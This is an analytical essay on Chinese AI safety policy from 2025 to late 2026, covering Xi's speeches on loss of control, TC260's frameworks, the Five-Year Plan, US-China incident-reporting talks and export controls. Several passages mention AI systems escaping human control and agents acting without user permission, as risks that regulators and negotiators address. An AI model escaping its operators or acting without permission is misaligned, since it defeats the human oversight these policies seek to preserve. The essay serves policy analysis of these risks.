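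The clearest result of Xi's speech came in September, when TC260 published a guide to AI emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* connects it to his request in April. The guide sorts incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels, the most serious of which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. It recommends that companies prepare response teams, run drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators. Like other TC260 guidance, it is officially voluntary. It briefly mentions AI that shares hacking techniques, but not loss of control or biological weapons. The guide is useful even for risks it omits, because a company that can already suspend a model quickly and reach the regulator would be better placed in a worse emergency.

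In October the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and added an article on AI, the kind of legislation Xi had asked for. Under the article, the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. The article is in a chapter on what the government will promote, and Concordia found no new binding obligations for developers and no mention of specific AI risks.

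The central government did name one frontier risk in November. Its white paper on arms control described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have civilian and weapons uses, as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believed this was the first policy document directly from the central government to mention that danger. The parts on biological and nuclear weapons do not mention AI. Concordia suggested that the government may simply have wanted to publicise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted. The white paper describes China's diplomatic position and creates no duties for Chinese developers.

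CAICT published its own ranking of AI risks that month. It rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term, and it recommended long-term monitoring. It did not discuss chemical or biological weapons, despite Yu's warning in July.

### The January 2026 session

Yu lectured the Politburo at its 30 January 2026 study session on "future industries". The summary in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) is almost entirely about industrial policy and does not mention AI. On safety, Xi told officials to balance development and security and to "guard against related risks".

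*Qiushi*, the CPC Central Committee's journal, printed the full speech on 1 June, the day after Xinhua's *Xi's article on developing future industries to be published* (2026) announced it. In the speech, Xi repeats the April 2025 phrase on monitoring, warning and emergency response. He then asks officials to prepare for new risks such as 技术失控 (technology getting out of control), breaches of ethics and abuse of data.

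| Occasion | Chinese | English | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study session, October 2018 | 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, reliable, and controllable" | AI |
| Third Plenum, July 2024 | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | AI |
| Study session, April 2025 (summary) | 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 | technology monitoring, risk warning, emergency response | AI |
| Study session, January 2026 (summary) | 防范相关风险 | "guard against related risks" | Future industries |
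| Study session, January 2026 (full speech) | 前瞻应对技术失控 | prepare in advance for technology getting out of control | Future industries |

The wording gets more specific over time, but the subject changes in the last two rows. In *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, Xi (2026) listed the fields he had in mind: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (mainly robots) and 6G. Only embodied intelligence is plainly a kind of AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* about a later speech by Xi, also took the January warning to be about future technologies in general. The January speech guides officials but does not bind companies, and it addresses loss of control of AI only by implication.

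Toner and Concordia both gave weight to what was missing from the April 2025 summary, such as generative AI and AGI. But Xinhua's editors left Xi's most striking warning out of the January summary, so they could have left out something similar in April. Nobody outside the Party can check, because the April speech is public only in summary.

### The Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the legislature met to approve the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy to 2030. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counted 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The claim in the article's heading that AI safety entered a Five-Year Plan "for the first time" is an overstatement, since the article also quotes a brief reference to AI safety technology in the previous plan. The new plan does have much more on AI safety, including provisions for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments,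 better laws and ethical guidelines, and risk management over the whole life of an AI system. The risk management provisions include monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which Xi had listed in nearly the same words eleven months earlier.

The Five-Year Plan was the most authoritative document to adopt Xi's wording. It commits ministries and provinces to work on AI risks until 2030, though it will affect companies only through later rules. The only specific risks its drafters named were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. They left out technology getting out of control, which Xi had spoken of less than two months before. Concordia defended the general language as sensible for a plan that has to last five years. That is reasonable, but the drafters did include examples, and all of them were familiar risks.

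The drafters were also more specific about development, naming multimodal AI, agents and more efficient training methods, and proposing "exploring pathways" towards AGI. Concordia called this the term's first appearance in a major national document since 2023, and noted that the Chinese for AGI can also mean just "general artificial intelligence". The drafters repeatedly addressed jobs too, with plans to monitor AI's effect on employment and retrain workers.

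The reports that accompanied the plan contained smaller changes in the same direction. In his annual work report, Li Qiang called for "improving AI governance", language that had not appeared in earlier work reports. The state planning commission promised to speed up a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks, slightly more specific wording than the year before. These reports set tasks for the government and did not single out frontier risks. The industry minister came closest, telling a press conference that AI must remain under people's control. In its report, the legislature again promised to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. The wording was substantively the same as the year before, except that AI now had its own sentence.

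## Xi's warnings about loss of control in 2026

Four months after the legislature approved the Five-Year Plan, Xi returned to the dangers of AI in two speeches. On 8 July 2026, in an otherwise mostly upbeat speech, he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), a note from the policy consultancy Trivium China, describes this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The words "increasingly apparent" suggest that some harm has begun to show, but the double-edged sword is a stock image that Zheng Nanning had also used about AI.

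### The Shanghai keynote

Nine days later Xi opened WAIC, attending for the first time. His keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), made four main points. The first was about innovation and encouraged open source, which means publishing AI models for anyone to download and change. The third was about respect for different civilisations, and the fourth was about the UN and help for developing countries.

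In his second point, Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, and to set up laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI stays under human control. In the next sentence he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He did not name the United States, but this is China's usual complaint about American limits on selling it chips.

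Xi mentioned loss of control only near the end, after announcing 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 of them. In the official English version, he says "we must" keep oversight precise and effective and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese in the bilingual text is a little stronger, because it uses the construction 越是…越要 ("the more… the more") to say that the faster the technology develops, the greater the need for timely measures against loss of control (失控). But in the same sentence, Xi said that officials must judge the degree (尺度) of regulation precisely, which is also a warning against too much regulation. He did not say how control might be lost or who would lose it.

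Much of Xi's safety language came from the April 2025 study session and the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. His use of 失控 (loss of control) about AI was new. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati called it his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, since his January warning had been about future technologies in general.

This time, as Arcesati pointed out, Xi spoke in public rather than in a closed study session, and Xinhua released the full text the same day, so readers can check what the official summaries omit. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) keeps the inherent and secondary risks and the early-warning systems but omits the sentence on loss of control. Xinhua's much shorter *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) omits it too. The summary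 of his January speech also left out loss of control. These omissions suggest that the officials who wrote the summaries did not consider loss of control one of his main messages.

Xi also wanted to win over his audience. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General spoke at the same ceremony, and China was launching the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body it had proposed a year earlier. A country that wants to host global AI governance has to talk about safety, whether or not its leaders privately fear AI.

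### How analysts read the speech

Arcesati doubted that Xi meant alignment risk, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. One reason was that "controllable" has a range of meanings in Chinese policy. Arcesati also cited an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the keynote. The essay seemed to favour a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. People could lose that kind of control by handing over too many decisions, even to AI systems that do exactly as they are told.

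Arcesati did see one hint of concern about flaws in model design in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, but it is a weak one. Xi's word for "secondary", 衍生, also means "derivative", and the "derivative risks" in TC260's earlier framework, as Geopolitechs summarises them, range from job losses and the electricity use of data centres to AI developing self-awareness beyond human control. If Xi was borrowing the regulator's vocabulary, he would count the most extreme of these as a secondary risk. Either way, his phrase probably covers loss of control, along with almost everything else that regulators worry about.

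Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was more impressed, and saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the two July speeches. Lu's explanation was that Chinese officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, but not now that they are approaching the frontier. The Beijing company Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference, which fits this explanation. Lu also thought China's leaders had a growing incentive to show foreign audiences that they have the same concerns, and left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

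Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Xu and Lu both assume that people worry more about AI risks as models become more capable, which seems plausible, but they disagree about how capable Chinese models are. If Lu is right, China's leaders will probably become more specific about frontier risks as the models improve.

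Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China read the speech as a sign that China was not ready to give up open source, because the popularity of free Chinese models is a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. But Schaefer expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Xi endorsed both open source and permanent human control without explaining how they fit together, given that a developer can shut down a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

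Concordia AI counted the keynote among the main safety news from the conference, titling its special edition of 28 July "China's key AI safety updates at WAIC, from President Xi to cybersecurity". Its annual report on the state of AI safety in China came out on 14 July, too early to cover the speech three days later. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, also saw interest in cybersecurity at the conference. He told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that he had noticed more discussion of the subject in China.

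Concordia AI also runs safety tests on leading models, and the results give some support to Xi's warning. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates". In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

### Whose control?

In late September, Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, gave the sharpest version of the political reading in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Lee argues that Americans are weighing safety against speed, while the Chinese are mainly weighing control against speed. By control, Lee means the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control".

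Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published that month in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. Chen's April 2025 essay in *Qiushi* had given AI only part of a paragraph, but this one was entirely about AI and set out six categories of risk. He began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing AI down.

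The essay is good evidence about the Ministry of State Security but weaker evidence about the whole leadership, because Chen's job is to protect the Party from its enemies and he could hardly have begun with anything else. However, there is similar evidence from other parts of the system. Human Rights in China (2026), an advocacy group, cites a July study by two research organisations which found that officials were writing more political requirements into the technical standards for generative AI. Lee adds that Chinese developers worry more about breaking content rules, which could endanger their business, than about crossing a future capability threshold.

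TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the best evidence on the other side. The committee published version 2.0 in September 2025, after AI models had developed into agents that can act on their own and small open-source models had made the technology easier to obtain. It added material on governance principles for preventing AI from escaping human control, according to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), a summary on ChinaTechNews. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Concordia's newsletter ran the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" on 10 September ("AIxBio" means the use of AI in biology), and covered the new framework two weeks later in "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump".

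Lee accepts that the latest framework covers both risks, but argues that the Chinese experts and officials who work on them have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries. That seems right, and the first framework already covered both risks. But the committee has revised the document twice and kept them in. If drafters had included the passage in 2024 only to impress foreigners, they could easily have dropped it since. Regulators were also turning the general principles into rules for AI agents, including one that users should keep the authority to make decisions. Such rules may do more than the framework, because an agent that acts without permission is a small-scale case of loss of control.

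The two readings are also less opposed than Lee's question suggests. A Party that wants to decide what AI systems tell the public needs systems that obey, and an AI system that escaped its operators would threaten the Party along with everyone else. Xi could mean the Party's control and still worry about losing it to an AI system. The difference matters most when the two aims compete for money and staff. So far, the tests for political content are more detailed than those for loss of control.

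### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 several leaders of American AI companies again called for slowing development of the most capable models, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown. Researchers at Anthropic had warned that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) noted that this drew attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

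The Chinese foreign ministry nevertheless dismissed the idea of a slowdown as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". President Trump rejected it too, denouncing efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

The ministry's reply is compatible with Xi's speech two months earlier, although it looks like a retreat. Xi had asked for safety measures that keep up with fast development, not for slower development. China also has an obvious reason to refuse a pause, which would preserve American companies' current lead. Thorbecke writes that Beijing sees the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. In a ChinaTalk article written before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, mentioned that Chinese state media had similarly accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

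The reply shows little about whether Chinese leaders fear loss of control, because a government that feared it but distrusted the Americans would have said much the same as one that did not fear it. The reply is better evidence that Beijing, at least in September 2026, was not willing to give up speed for safety on terms that Americans had proposed.

### Talks with the United States

When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* said that this promised to end a two-year freeze on direct engagement over AI safety and could lead to more substantive breakthroughs.

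China may have mixed motives for talking about AI safety. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker who had worked on the issue under President Biden recalled that China at first gave the subject a "cold shoulder", partly out of anger at export controls. The speaker said China changed its approach after realising that the world expected the two strongest countries to lead, and that there was little downside. China could have acted on these diplomatic reasons without much fear of AI.

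Chinese and US officials held a first exchange on AI alongside trade talks in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange as "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the summit, Xi again said that AI must stay under human control. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

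At the summit, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also on ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would be "by November". China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout and said "in November". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the new name.

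After the summit, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, which had spoken to people involved in the negotiations, described what the Chinese side might raise next in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). The article suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do when a country fails to report. The examples include a model escaping. These proposals are much more specific than a general call for human control, and are hard to read as about censorship. But the article is a commentary by a media account, not a position the government has adopted.

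The American side had a partly similar list. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

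Some American analysts expected little from the talks. Before a Trump–Xi summit, McGuire predicted in a Council on Foreign Relations article, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. That pressure could confirm the Chinese suspicion that safety is a pretext.

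Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi urged the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

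The next day Bessent announced another agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. This idea is narrower than the one in Xi's July speech, because a commander can approve every strike and still rely on a system that nobody understands.

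On 24 November, Caixin still described the dialogue's next session as planned for that month. The description ran alongside a column by Gilad Abiri, who proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

### Export controls and the companies

Meanwhile, China was preparing its own limits on foreign access to its models. From June 2026, the commerce ministry led private talks about restricting the most advanced ones, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

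OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the controls are meant to prevent Western acquisition and technology transfer. It says the plans also covered chip technology and key training data. In July, Arcesati had been unsure whether the discussion came from concern about alignment or about leaking know-how. Leakage is more likely to be the main motive, because the plans included chip technology and because keeping a dangerous model inside China would not protect people there from it.

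China introduced new AI export controls in October. Concordia analysed them in its newsletter of 29 October and described them in the headline as "not the end of open weight", meaning that Chinese companies would still be able to publish models for download. That is consistent with Xi's support for open source in July.

Some companies were becoming more careful on their own. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, delayed publishing its GLM-5.3 model, citing safety as a reason. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified a delay that way before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company was worried about hackers misusing the model, not about the model escaping. Concordia also reported in October that Moonshot was limiting its Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

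Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (1 December 2026) that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported any safety test results alongside a release in the past year, according to a Concordia figure quoted in Jewish World Review.
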